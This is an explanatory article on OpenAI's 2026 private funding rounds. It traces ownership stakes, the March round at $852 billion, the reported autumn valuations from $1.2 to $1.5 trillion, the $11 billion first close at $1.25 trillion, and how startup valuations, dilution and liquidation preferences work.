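# OpenAI's 2026 private funding round and the proposed $1.5 trillion valuation

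## OpenAI's owners and funding before September 2026

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. In September 2026, news organizations reported that it was considering selling new shares at a price that would value the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its valuation had been about $500 billion in October 2025 and $852 billion in March 2026. Whether the higher price made sense depends partly on who already owned OpenAI, what they had paid, and how much of that money the company had received.

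The company sells access to its AI models. Individuals subscribe to ChatGPT, businesses buy versions for their staff, and software developers pay to call the models from their own programs through an application programming interface (API). The company also offers Codex, a coding agent that writes software on instruction, and has a young advertising business. When OpenAI (2026) announced its funding on March 31, it reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and over 50 million subscribers, so about one user in eighteen was paying. It also reported revenue of $2 billion a month, more than 40% of it from business customers.

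OpenAI is a private company, so its shares aren't listed on a stock exchange and it doesn't have to publish regular accounts. Many figures about it therefore come from leaks. Some of the most reliable facts come from its shareholders Amazon, Microsoft and SoftBank, which are listed companies and have to report their large investments.

A private company can raise money through a funding round, in which it sells shares to a group of investors on common terms, often for payment in parts. An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange, after which the public can trade them. In the United States, a company can begin with a confidential filing, in which it sends draft IPO papers on Form S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which reviews them before the public can see them. Filing does not commit the company to an IPO.

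### Who controls the company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission was, and is, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely an AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to pay for larger-scale research. The subsidiary capped its investors' profits until a restructuring on October 28, 2025, which followed nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

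OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the company after its restructuring. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which must advance its stated mission and consider the interests of people other than its shareholders. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. OpenAI gave no separate figure for employees.

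The Foundation controls OpenAI through special voting rights that no other shareholder has. These rights let it appoint every member of the company's board and replace any of them at any time. In October 2025, Microsoft owned slightly more of the company than the Foundation did but could not appoint any directors. Under the same rules, investors who buy shares at a valuation of $852 billion or $1.5 trillion get a share of any gains but no right to appoint directors.

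The Foundation's independence from the company it controls is uncertain because the two boards are mostly the same people. After the restructuring, the Foundation's board had eight members, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and seven of the eight also sat on the company's board. The exception, Zico Kolter, chairs the safety and security committee and attends company board meetings as a nonvoting observer. OpenAI promised that within a year a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board.

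Some critics thought the nonprofit had sold too cheaply. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whose case appears in Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, argued that a deal at fair market value would have left it with over half the shares, since it was giving up its claim on the trillions the company might earn if AGI went well. On top of its 26% stake, the Foundation holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares later, which pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. At the October 2025 share count, a tenfold rise would value the company at about $5 trillion, more than three times the proposed $1.5 trillion valuation.

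### The round of March 2026

OpenAI's valuation had been rising quickly. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) lists earlier valuations of $157 billion in October 2024 and $300 billion in March 2025, both including the money raised. The table starts with the restructuring.

| Date | Valuation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| October 28, 2025 | About $500 billion | OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26% at about $130 billion |
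| February 27, 2026 | $730 billion, before new money | Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised $110 billion |
| March 31, 2026 | $852 billion, including new money | Investors had promised $122 billion in all |

The last two rows show the same valuation, first without the new money and then with it. Excluding that money, OpenAI's valuation rose 46% in four months, from $500 billion to $730 billion.

Three companies promised nine-tenths of the money in the round. Amazon promised $50 billion, while the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank promised $30 billion each. Amazon and Nvidia are also OpenAI's suppliers. The remaining $12 billion came from many venture and asset management firms, from Microsoft, and from individuals, who put in over $3 billion through their banks.

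OpenAI described the $122 billion as "committed capital". When the round closed, The Information, a technology news site, warned that these were commitments and not necessarily cash. Axios' *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors* (2026) gives the payment timetable. Nvidia and SoftBank were each due to pay $10 billion on July 1 and another $10 billion on October 1, and $35 billion of Amazon's money had no fixed date. These later payments total $75 billion, so at most $47 billion, well under half of the round, was due around the closing.

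Amazon's $35 billion was the least certain part of the funding. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the SEC on February 27, gives the terms. Amazon had to pay a first $15 billion on March 31. It could pay the other $35 billion at any time, but didn't have to until OpenAI either met certain milestones or listed its shares in the United States. The agreement would end if Amazon had not invested the money by December 31, 2028.

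Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) describes a single technological milestone. GeekWire, a Seattle news site, went through the filings and found the milestone's definition blacked out. Some journalists guessed that it was AGI. Altman seemed to dismiss this in a television interview, saying "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". That isn't quite a denial, because a payment triggered by AGI is different from a deal that ends when AGI is reached.

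Amazon completed its $50 billion investment in OpenAI early. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* gives the figures from Amazon's July 31 filing: $15 billion in the first quarter, $13.7 billion in the second, and the last $21.3 billion after June 30. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon gave no reason for paying early.

A possible reason comes from 张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting. It says that neither of the two conditions had been met, and cites unnamed people who said Amazon agreed to invest the full amount only after OpenAI renegotiated its cloud contract with Microsoft in April. The old contract had given Microsoft near-exclusive control over OpenAI's cloud services, and Microsoft had reportedly considered suing over the Amazon deal. This explanation rests on anonymous sources, but it fits the timing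 of Amazon's second payment, which came between April and June. Descriptions of the $35 billion as waiting on an IPO were therefore right in March but out of date by August.

SoftBank made its third and last $10 billion payment on schedule on October 1, using money from bonds it had sold in September, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), which drew on SoftBank's results. The payment brought SoftBank's total investment in OpenAI to $64.6 billion.

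### Stakes after the round

No complete official list of OpenAI's shareholders is public. A table that circulated in April 2026 as a leak is a poor substitute. The VC Corner, a newsletter that reproduced its contents, noted that the table was labeled "estimated/reconstructed — not an official disclosure". Longport's *Leaked OpenAI Equity Structure* reports that the table gave Microsoft 26.79% and the Foundation 25.8%, almost exactly what they had in October 2025, even though OpenAI had just agreed to sell a great many new shares. Such a sale reduces the percentage held by any shareholder who doesn't buy enough of the new shares to keep up.

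A better estimate accounts for dilution. The new money was 14% of the $852 billion, so each existing holder would keep about 86% of its old percentage, plus whatever it bought in the round. SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) put the group's stake at about 11%. Adjusting that for dilution and adding $30 billion of new shares gives 12.9%, close to the forecast of approximately 13% in SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). The method seems to work, at least for SoftBank, the one large holder that has published figures for both before and after the round.

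The right-hand column below uses the same method for the others, assuming that every investor paid in full and that OpenAI issued no other shares, for instance to staff or in takeovers.

| Holder | Latest sourced stake | Estimate with the whole $122 billion paid |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% (October 2025) | 22% |
| Microsoft | About 27% (March 31, 2026) | 23%, plus anything it bought in the round |
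| SoftBank | About 13% (October 1, 2026) | 13% |
| Amazon | About 5% (end of July 2026) | 6% |
| Nvidia | 3.47% (unofficial table, April 2026) | 3.5% |
| Employees and all other investors | 47%, then including SoftBank (October 2025) | About a third |

Microsoft's 27% comes from its quarterly report, as relayed by a post on the site Bubbles, and is as of the day the round closed, before most of the new money had come in. The 5% for Amazon is a press figure, also given in *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion* (Lee, 2026). It is slightly lower than simple division suggests, and Amazon declined to comment on it. Altman reportedly took no shares in the restructured company, and the unofficial table lists none for him.

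The Foundation's shrinking stake does not reduce its power over the board, which comes from its special voting rights.

### The IPO filing, and Anthropic

In October 2025, before the March round, The Japan Times carried a report, citing three people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI was preparing for an IPO that could value it at up to $1 trillion. The company was considering filing as early as the second half of 2026, and its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told associates that it aimed to list in 2027.

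The filing came slightly ahead of that schedule. On June 8, 2026, OpenAI published a short notice, *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), saying that it had recently submitted the draft and was announcing this because it expected the news to leak. It had not decided on timing and warned that "it may be a while". Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were working with it on a possible listing, according to Ghaffary and Lipschultz (2026) in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic*.

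This filing probably did not make Amazon pay its last $21.3 billion a few weeks later. Under the terms GeekWire set out, a confidential filing could start the payment process once OpenAI notified Amazon. Amazon then had until four weeks after the notice or five business days after the public version of the S-1, whichever came later, and there was no public version in July.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is OpenAI's closest rival, had filed its own draft papers a week earlier. On May 28 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion including the new money, overtaking OpenAI's March valuation by $113 billion. It reported annualized revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, of more than $47 billion. OpenAI's March revenue of $2 billion a month is $24 billion a year, though the figures are about two months apart and the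 companies may count revenue differently.

OpenAI and Anthropic shared backers. Three of the four firms that led Anthropic's round, Altimeter, Dragoneer and Sequoia, had bought OpenAI shares in March. Besides its $50 billion in OpenAI, Amazon had promised Anthropic up to $33 billion and had paid $18 billion of that by the end of July.

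## What was reported, and what investors finally paid

Between September and December 2026, newspapers reported four valuations of OpenAI: $1.2 trillion, $1.5 trillion, $1.4 trillion and $1.25 trillion. These were different kinds of prices, not competing estimates of the same one, and investors bought shares only at the $1.25 trillion valuation.

An investor's proposal is a price that would-be buyers offer to pay. An asking price is what the company thinks it should get. A target in talks is the price under discussion when the company negotiates with specific investors over a specific amount of money. All three can change or be dropped, because nobody has signed anything. A paid price is one at which investors have bought shares.

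Almost all the news came from the Financial Times, Bloomberg, The New York Times, CNBC, Reuters and The Wall Street Journal, which relied on unnamed sources and, in one case, leaked documents. The table gives the date of each report.

| Date (2026) | Reported by | Valuation | Money | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 15 | Financial Times, Bloomberg | About $1.2 trillion, or more | No amount | Investors' proposal |
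| September 16 | The New York Times | At least $1.5 trillion | No amount | Asking price |
| September 29 | Bloomberg | About $1.4 trillion, before new money | At least $30 billion | Target in talks |
| October 20 | Reuters | More than $1.4 trillion | About $30 billion | Target in talks |
| October 22 | CNBC, Bloomberg | $1.25 trillion, before new money | Up to $30 billion | Target in talks |
| October 30 | Financial Times | $1.25 trillion | About $20 billion | Target in talks |
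| November 2 | The Wall Street Journal | $1.25 trillion | Less than half of $30 billion | Target in talks, partly filled |
| November 6 | Bloomberg, Reuters | $1.25 trillion | $11 billion | Paid price |
| November 12 | CNBC, as relayed on X | $1.25 trillion | $15 billion | Paid price for $11 billion; the rest is unclear |
| December 1 | Financial Times | $1.25 trillion | About $11 billion of up to $20 billion | Paid price; still a target for the rest |

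### September: an offer and a higher demand

The Financial Times first reported on September 15 that OpenAI had held early talks, started by large investors, about a round at a valuation of about $1.2 trillion. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) covers this report alongside the other early ones. Bloomberg's sources said the same day that any decision would depend on the timing of the IPO, and that extra money could let OpenAI list one or two quarters later. That week, The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* also described early talks, at "$1.2 trillion or more".

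It was unclear who had proposed the $1.5 trillion figure until September 16, when The New York Times reported, according to Dina, that investors had approached OpenAI with a proposal at $1.2 trillion and that OpenAI believed it should get at least $1.5 trillion. The company pointed to growing demand for its coding agent Codex and to its latest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The newspaper's sources stressed that OpenAI had decided nothing and that the plans might change.

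The $1.5 trillion figure was therefore first reported as a seller's response to a bid, and it was 25% higher than that bid. None of the later reports describes an investor who agreed to it.

Bloomberg also said in its first report that OpenAI was examining the legal limits on what it could tell private investors before an IPO, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI In Talks For Fresh Funding Round At Over $1.2 Trillion Valuation*. A company that has filed draft IPO papers with the regulator can't freely share information with selected investors. The issue had become more important by December, when investors were complaining about how little they could see of OpenAI's finances.

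On September 29, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI aimed to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion, not counting the new money. Its sources described a bridge round, meant to provide capital in place of an IPO, and said the discussions were at an early stage. The Straits Times republished the report as *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026).

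Within two weeks, the price had already slipped below what OpenAI was asking. This is true even if the $1.4 trillion figure from The New York Times' sources left out the $30 billion, since adding it brings the total to $1.43 trillion.

### October: a lower price, then a smaller round

In most funding rounds, investors submit terms, and one of them, the lead investor, negotiates the price with the company. The others then join at that price. OpenAI didn't do this at first. *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays an October 5 Bloomberg report that OpenAI was presenting $1.4 trillion as a fixed price and had no lead investor.

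This makes the $1.4 trillion figure hard to classify. It counts as a target in talks, because OpenAI was discussing it with investors and for a stated amount. But OpenAI had set it alone and no investor had accepted it, which makes it close to an asking price. Outsiders could learn from it what OpenAI hoped to get, but little about what anyone would pay.

On October 20, Reuters reported that SoftBank and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, were discussing joining the round, still at a valuation of more than $1.4 trillion. OpenAI wanted commitments before Anthropic's IPO, expected in mid-November. EconoTimes' *Reuters: SoftBank, MGX Discuss Joining OpenAI's $30 Billion Round* (2026) attributes this quick timetable to competition with Anthropic for some of the same investors.

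Two days later, on October 22, CNBC reported that OpenAI was close to raising up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which was $150 billion, or about 11%, below the earlier figure. The Financial Times, citing documents it had seen, reported that some investors had pushed back on the higher valuation, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026). Two weeks earlier, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion lower than the company had signaled, which probably made the higher valuation harder to defend.

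Investors from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were now to lead the round with Coatue, an American investment firm, though Bloomberg described Coatue as still in talks. 凤凰网's *OpenAI拟融资至多300亿美元，投前估值1.25万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese account of the CNBC report, specifies that the $1.25 trillion excluded the new money. OpenAI told investors that Thursday that it wanted signatures by the end of the following week, October 30. It hadn't settled the final size, according to Wheatley's *OpenAI closing on $30B 'bridge' funding round to tide it over* (2026), and it was pitching the round as "opportunistic", a word suggesting that it was taking the money because the terms were good and not because it had to.

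On October 30, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was seeking about $20 billion, still at a $1.25 trillion valuation. EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) describes the $20 billion as a fundraising goal, not an amount raised.

OpenAI cut its price by 11%, from a valuation of $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, and then had to cut the size of the round by a third. A seller who lowers the price normally hopes to sell at least as much as before, so the second cut indicates that demand, already thin at $1.4 trillion, was still thin at the lower price.

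### November: the first $11 billion

The Wall Street Journal reported on November 2 that OpenAI had raised less than half of its original $30 billion target, according to *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026). "Raised" probably meant promised, because the money seems to have arrived four days later. On November 6, Bloomberg's sources said that investors had wired OpenAI $11 billion that day and that up to $9 billion more might follow, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).

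This was the round's first close, the point at which the first investors have signed and paid while the round stays open to others. They paid at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which had previously been a target. The investors had proposed $1.2 trillion in September and OpenAI had wanted $1.5 trillion, so OpenAI got $50 billion more than the proposal, about a sixth of the difference.

Reuters had its own source for the $11 billion, and two investors told the agency that SoftBank and MGX had taken part (*OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, 2026). Both reports still rely on anonymous sources, but the valuation has better support because OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said publicly that the round was still open at a valuation nearly 50% above that of the March round (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March*, 2026).

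Friar, the only person named in connection with any of these prices, gave no dollar figure. Her description, "almost one-and-a-half", fits a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which is 1.47 times March's $852 billion. It rules out $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion, which are 1.64 and 1.76 times the March valuation.

### Was it $11 billion or $15 billion?

A second amount appeared on November 12, when an X account called Wall St. Engine posted that OpenAI had raised $15 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, crediting CNBC. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reproduces the post. Four minutes after that post, the prediction market Kalshi posted the same figure without naming a source. Both posts were very likely based on the same report, so one probably doesn't confirm the other.

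The Financial Times reported on the round again on December 1, citing six people familiar with the fundraising. According to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI had secured about $11 billion in a first close, was having difficulty raising the rest, and had extended the period in which investors could commit.

The safest conclusion is that investors had paid at least $11 billion; $15 billion is possible but poorly supported. Both amounts could be right if the $15 billion includes signed promises on top of the cash, or if another $4 billion arrived after the first close and went uncounted in December. But the later and better-sourced report gives $11 billion as the total secured so far, which makes both explanations less likely. The lower figure is 55% of the reduced $20 billion target, and the higher is 75%.

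The latest account, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, December 4, 2026), describes OpenAI as still struggling to reach $20 billion and mentions no second payment.

Such difficulty was new for OpenAI. Since ChatGPT came out, it had usually raised more than it aimed for, according to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026), which draws on the same Financial Times report. Investors told the newspaper that they were frustrated by how opaque OpenAI's finances were and worried by how quickly it was spending cash. AI stocks had also fallen, and Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in its IPO. One investor in both companies called OpenAI "the biggest loser" from that listing. In hindsight, the rush in October to sign up investors before Anthropic went public looks sensible, even though it only partly succeeded.

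### Who took part

Journalists named a good many more investors in talks than they later named as having paid.

| Investor | Last reported position |
|---|---|
| MGX | Took part in the first close; amount unknown |
| SoftBank | Took part in the first close; amount unknown |
| Other UAE funds | In talks in October, for up to $10 billion together with MGX |
| Coatue | In talks in late October to co-lead the round |
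| BlackRock | In talks in October |
| University of California endowment | Had held talks by October 5 |
| Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz | Had held talks by October 5 |

Coatue and the others may well have paid too. Bloomberg's sources didn't name the investors behind the $11 billion, and Reuters' sources named only two and didn't say the list was complete. Deutscher mentions Microsoft as a possible participant because it had joined at least four earlier rounds, not because anyone said it had joined this one.

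Both confirmed investors already owned OpenAI shares and had helped lead the March round, which makes the first close a weaker test of the price. SoftBank owned about 13% of the company at the start of October, so every $100 billion added to OpenAI's valuation raises the paper value of its stake by about $13 billion. This gives SoftBank a reason to support a high price that a new investor wouldn't have. The sale was also small, since $11 billion buys a little under 0.9% of OpenAI at a valuation of $1.25 trillion plus the new money.

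SoftBank's October 1 payment was part of the March round, at that round's lower price, and is separate from its new investment. The $64.6 billion total SoftBank reported at the time excludes whatever it invested in the first close.

MGX is an unusual shareholder because it holds stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the AI developer that Elon Musk founded. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, and it had raised close to $50 billion during the year, according to Stanciuc. One person told CNBC that OpenAI was also negotiating a deal for more computing capacity from the UAE. Nobody reported that the investment and the computing deal were linked. If they were, the Emirati investors would have been paying partly for something other than shares, and the price would be a less reliable measure of the shares' value.

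OpenAI could also seek money from individuals, having opened a round to retail investors for the first time in March, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI closes record $122 billion round at $852 billion valuation* (2026). One adviser to wealthy people told the Financial Times that none of their clients had shown interest in the new round, and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors. One adviser's experience doesn't show that wealthy people in general stayed away, but it does fit a first close in which the only known buyers were existing shareholders.

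### Headlines that mixed up the prices

No completed sale valued OpenAI at $1.5 trillion. The figure dates from September, when OpenAI thought it was worth that much. By late November, investors had valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion at its IPO.

Reports differ on whether OpenAI first sought $1.5 trillion. Two investors told Reuters in November that it did, but Dina writes that OpenAI first sought $1.4 trillion, and The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026) quotes the Financial Times on a September goal of at least $1.4 trillion. The reports probably differ because they date the start of the sale differently. OpenAI named $1.5 trillion in mid-September, while it was deciding whether to raise money, and proposed $1.4 trillion to investors once it had settled on raising $30 billion.

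Another figure of 1.5 trillion appeared in Singapore, but it was almost certainly Bloomberg's US$1.2 trillion converted to Singapore dollars. When The Straits Times republished Bloomberg's September 29 article, it linked a mention of the earlier US$1.2 trillion report to a page on its own site whose address gives the valuation as "over 1.5 trillion". The same article converts US$30 billion into S$38.4 billion, and at that rate US$1.2 trillion is S$1.54 trillion. The New York Times published a different figure, US$1.5 trillion, at almost the same time. Someone who saw both could reasonably have thought that two newsrooms had confirmed the same price, when one was describing the investors' offer and the other the company's reply.

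Some headlines misreported the $1.2 trillion valuation. Hilotin's *OpenAI targets mind-boggling $1.2 trillion valuation in shock new funding talks* presents it as OpenAI's goal, but investors proposed it and OpenAI thought it too low. Others confused the company's valuation with the size of the round. Read literally, the title of The Express Tribune's *OpenAI eyes $1.2 trillion funding round* (2026) means that OpenAI hoped to raise $1.2 trillion, but it went on to seek $30 billion.

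Calling the round "closed" was also misleading, because only its first part had closed. A note under Kalshi's post in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI raises $15 billion at a $1.25 trillion private valuation* (2026) describes OpenAI as having closed a funding round, but Friar had said only days before that the round was open, and OpenAI was still looking for money in December.

### What the unnamed sources stood to gain

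People who talk to reporters about an unfinished deal often have a stake in it. In September, an investor could have leaked the $1.2 trillion price to give every other investor a reason to refuse to pay more, and OpenAI could have answered with $1.5 trillion to make $1.4 trillion look like a concession. The New York Times report may have been OpenAI's counteroffer, since it appeared one day after the first stories and listed reasons for the higher price. This is a guess, because the newspaper described its sources only as people familiar with the matter, which covers bankers, lawyers and investors as well as staff.

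Existing shareholders make the guessing harder because they want to buy new shares cheaply but also want the shares they already own to look expensive.

Several details in the early reports suited OpenAI. The Financial Times, Bloomberg and CNBC all reported that investors had made the first approach, which may be true but also makes a company look as though it is in no hurry to raise money. On September 29 one person told Bloomberg that investor demand was driving the round, and one person said that OpenAI's annualized revenue had grown 70% since July. Whoever supplied the growth figure, it helped OpenAI as a seller. The report nine days later of a revenue shortfall of roughly $20 billion was good reason for investors to give that figure less weight.

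The October 22 reports were right about the $1.25 trillion price. They were wrong that OpenAI was close to raising up to $30 billion, or at least this was no longer true by the deadline eight days later. News of a deadline also helps a seller, because it leads hesitant investors to think that others are about to sign.

By December, leaks described a struggling round, which could help investors who were still bargaining. But investors who already own OpenAI shares lose when others doubt the company, so their complaints about its finances deserve more weight than its admirers' claims of strong demand in September. The adviser whose clients stayed out appeared to have less at stake than either group of investors.

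## What a $1.5 trillion valuation measures

When investors paid $11 billion for new OpenAI shares in November, more than 99% of the company stayed with its existing owners. A valuation takes the price of the few shares in such a sale and applies it to every share in the company:

Valuation = price of one new share × total number of shares

The total usually includes more than the shares people already own, as Gornall and Strebulaev (2017) explain in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*. It also counts employees' stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price, and options the company has set aside for future staff but not yet granted. In October 2014, for example, the payments company Square sold investors $150 million of shares at $15.46 each. It had 388 million shares and options in all, which at that price gave it a valuation of $6 billion.

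OpenAI hasn't published its own share count. That count probably leaves out the Foundation's warrant for extra shares, because the stakes OpenAI announced in October 2025 add up to 100% without the warrant.

### Before and after the new money

Suppose that OpenAI had just 730 shares before its March round. (It has many more, but the percentages come out the same.) The pre-money valuation, which leaves out the new investment, was $730 billion, so each share cost $1 billion. Investors promised $122 billion and were due 122 new shares. That made 852 shares at the same $1 billion each, for a post-money valuation of $852 billion.

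The proposed $1.5 trillion is about 2.1 times the March pre-money valuation of $730 billion and about 1.8 times the post-money valuation of $852 billion. If the $1.5 trillion was a pre-money figure, 1.8 is the better measure of the rise in the share price, because by autumn the company's shares included those issued in March. Dividing by $730 billion counts the $122 billion that investors put in as a gain. If the $1.5 trillion was a post-money figure, the share price would have risen slightly less. With $30 billion of new money included, for example, it would have been about 1.7 times the March price. Nobody had said how much OpenAI would raise when the figure first appeared, so it can't be converted from one basis to the other.

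The later prices, $1.4 trillion and $1.25 trillion, were both pre-money figures when Bloomberg and CNBC first reported them, according to The Straits Times and Dina. But CNBC was describing a deal still under negotiation. When the first $11 billion arrived two weeks later, Reuters wrote only that the round "values the company at $1.25 trillion" (*OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*).

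Investors paid between 44% and 47% more per share than in March, whether or not the $1.25 trillion includes the new money. If it excludes the new money, the post-money valuation was $1.261 trillion after the first close and would reach $1.27 trillion if OpenAI raised its full $20 billion. If it includes the full $20 billion, the pre-money valuation was $1.23 trillion.

New shares also dilute the existing owners, who together give up a stake equal to the new money divided by the post-money valuation. The table shows the stake they would have given up if OpenAI had raised $30 billion at each of the reported prices, treating every price as pre-money and keeping the 852 imaginary shares.

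| Pre-money valuation | Price per imaginary share | New shares for $30 billion | Stake the existing owners give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.2 trillion | $1.41 billion | 21.3 | 2.4% |
| $1.25 trillion | $1.47 billion | 20.4 | 2.3% |
| $1.4 trillion | $1.64 billion | 18.3 | 2.1% |
| $1.5 trillion | $1.76 billion | 17.0 | 2.0% |

Between the investors' proposal and OpenAI's asking price, the difference is less than half a percentage point.

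### Cash, market value and takeover price

OpenAI received $11 billion in the first close. The other $1.25 trillion was not money the company could spend, but an estimate of what its existing shares would be worth at the price investors paid in that close.

The same multiplication gives a listed company's market value, but that share price comes from large numbers of people trading every day, and holders who think it is too high can sell. In a private sale, the company chooses which investors to approach, and those who think the price is too high stay out without affecting it. 24/7 Wall St. called the $1.25 trillion the new ceiling for measuring every listed AI company, which treats a price from one private sale as comparable to prices from continuous trading.

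The private price also applies only to a small number of shares. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI had not filled a $20 billion round by early December. To sell a tenth of the company at that price, its owners would have needed buyers with about $126 billion. They would almost certainly have had to accept less per share.

A buyer of a whole company usually pays more than the going share price because it gets control as well as a share of the profits. At OpenAI, the Foundation controls the board, so someone could buy every share the Foundation doesn't own and still be unable to appoint a director. The valuation is therefore a poor guide to a takeover price, and nobody has reported a takeover offer that would be a better guide.

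### Why the price mattered so much

OpenAI and its investors argued over the price for two months, even though it makes little difference to dilution. Existing owners also care about how much their stakes are worth on paper. The Foundation owned an estimated 22% of OpenAI before the autumn round. Raising $30 billion would have left it with 21.5% at a $1.2 trillion valuation and 21.6% at $1.5 trillion, but its stake would have been worth $264 billion on paper at the lower valuation and $330 billion at the higher one.

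The valuation affects buyers' returns because it sets the price they pay for each share. Someone who bought at a $1.5 trillion valuation would pay 25% more per share than someone who bought at $1.2 trillion. If the share price later rose to the equivalent of $1.8 trillion, the first buyer would make 20% and the second 50%.

Earlier investors care about the price of a new round because it affects the reported value of their own holdings. Gornall and Strebulaev found that mutual funds and venture capital funds typically revalue all their shares in a private company at the price of its latest round, even when their shares carry different rights from the ones sold in that round. A fund can therefore report a gain after a new round without selling any shares.

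Several participants in OpenAI's first close were in this position. Deutscher's summary of Bloomberg's report says the sources named no backers, but a fuller account, 凤凰网's *消息称OpenAI完成110亿美元首期新融资 估值1.25万亿美元* (2026), lists Coatue and the fund manager T. Rowe Price among the first to pay. According to OpenAI, both had also invested in March, when accounts advised by T. Rowe Price helped lead the round. OpenAI also announced in March that several exchange-traded funds run by ARK Invest would hold its shares. The public can trade these funds daily, so their managers need some value for the OpenAI shares they hold.

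SoftBank shows the largest gap between the new investment under discussion and the paper gain on an existing stake. On the day of the first close, 钛媒体's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方，软银和Coatue拟各投资数亿美元* reported that SoftBank and Coatue were each discussing investing several hundred million dollars, while a group of Emirati investors would put in several billion. SoftBank's existing 13% stake in OpenAI was worth about $111 billion at the March valuation and about $163 billion at the November one, a paper gain of $52 billion.

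The gain would have come at a good time for SoftBank, which reported a net loss of 1.12 trillion yen (about $7.1 billion) for the quarter to September, when analysts had expected a profit, according to 观点新媒体's *软银第二财季亏损1.12万亿日元 对OpenAI累计投资646亿美元* (2026). None of this proves that SoftBank overpaid. It had an even stronger reason to support a $1.4 trillion valuation, but OpenAI didn't get one.

Employees have a stake in the price too, since options are part of their pay. A higher valuation makes existing options look more valuable and lets a company offer a new recruit the same dollar amount with fewer shares. But the headline price can greatly overstate what options are worth. Many of Square's employee options in 2014 let staff buy shares at $9.11. The newest investors had paid $15.46, so a common rule of thumb valued each option at the difference, about $6.34. Gornall and Strebulaev's estimate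 was $2.85, because the options were for ordinary shares and the investors had bought shares with better terms.

The last private price also becomes a benchmark for the IPO and for comparison with rivals. Bloomberg's September report noted that $1.4 trillion would put OpenAI back above Anthropic's last private valuation. By November the comparison was with Anthropic's IPO, in which Anthropic hoped for a $1.5 trillion valuation. According to Deutscher, one Anthropic shareholder thought a valuation closer to $1 trillion was realistic. A private price that is too high helps a company look like the leader before its IPO, but makes the IPO awkward.

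### Rights that older shares lack

The formula at the start of this section assumes that every share is worth as much as the newest one. This is roughly true of listed companies, most of which have one main kind of share. In private companies, founders and employees usually hold common shares, while investors buy preferred shares, which carry protections that common shares lack. The most common protection is a liquidation preference, which gives investors the right to get their money back before common shareholders receive anything if the company is sold or closes down.

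Take a company that sells $100 million of new preferred shares at a post-money valuation of $1 billion, so the new investors own 10%. If a buyer later pays $2 billion for the company, they convert their shares into common shares and receive 10%, or $200 million. If a buyer pays only $500 million, 10% would be $50 million, so they take their $100 million back instead and the common shareholders bear the loss. In symbols, the new investors receive

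max { (I ÷ P) × X, min(I, X) }

where I is what they invested, P is the post-money valuation and X is what the buyer pays. A common share has no such floor. The $1 billion valuation nevertheless prices every common share as if it had one.

Some investors negotiate stronger terms. They may have the right to be repaid before earlier investors as well as common shareholders. They may also be able to block an IPO at a low price, or be guaranteed extra shares if the IPO price falls below an agreed level (an IPO ratchet).

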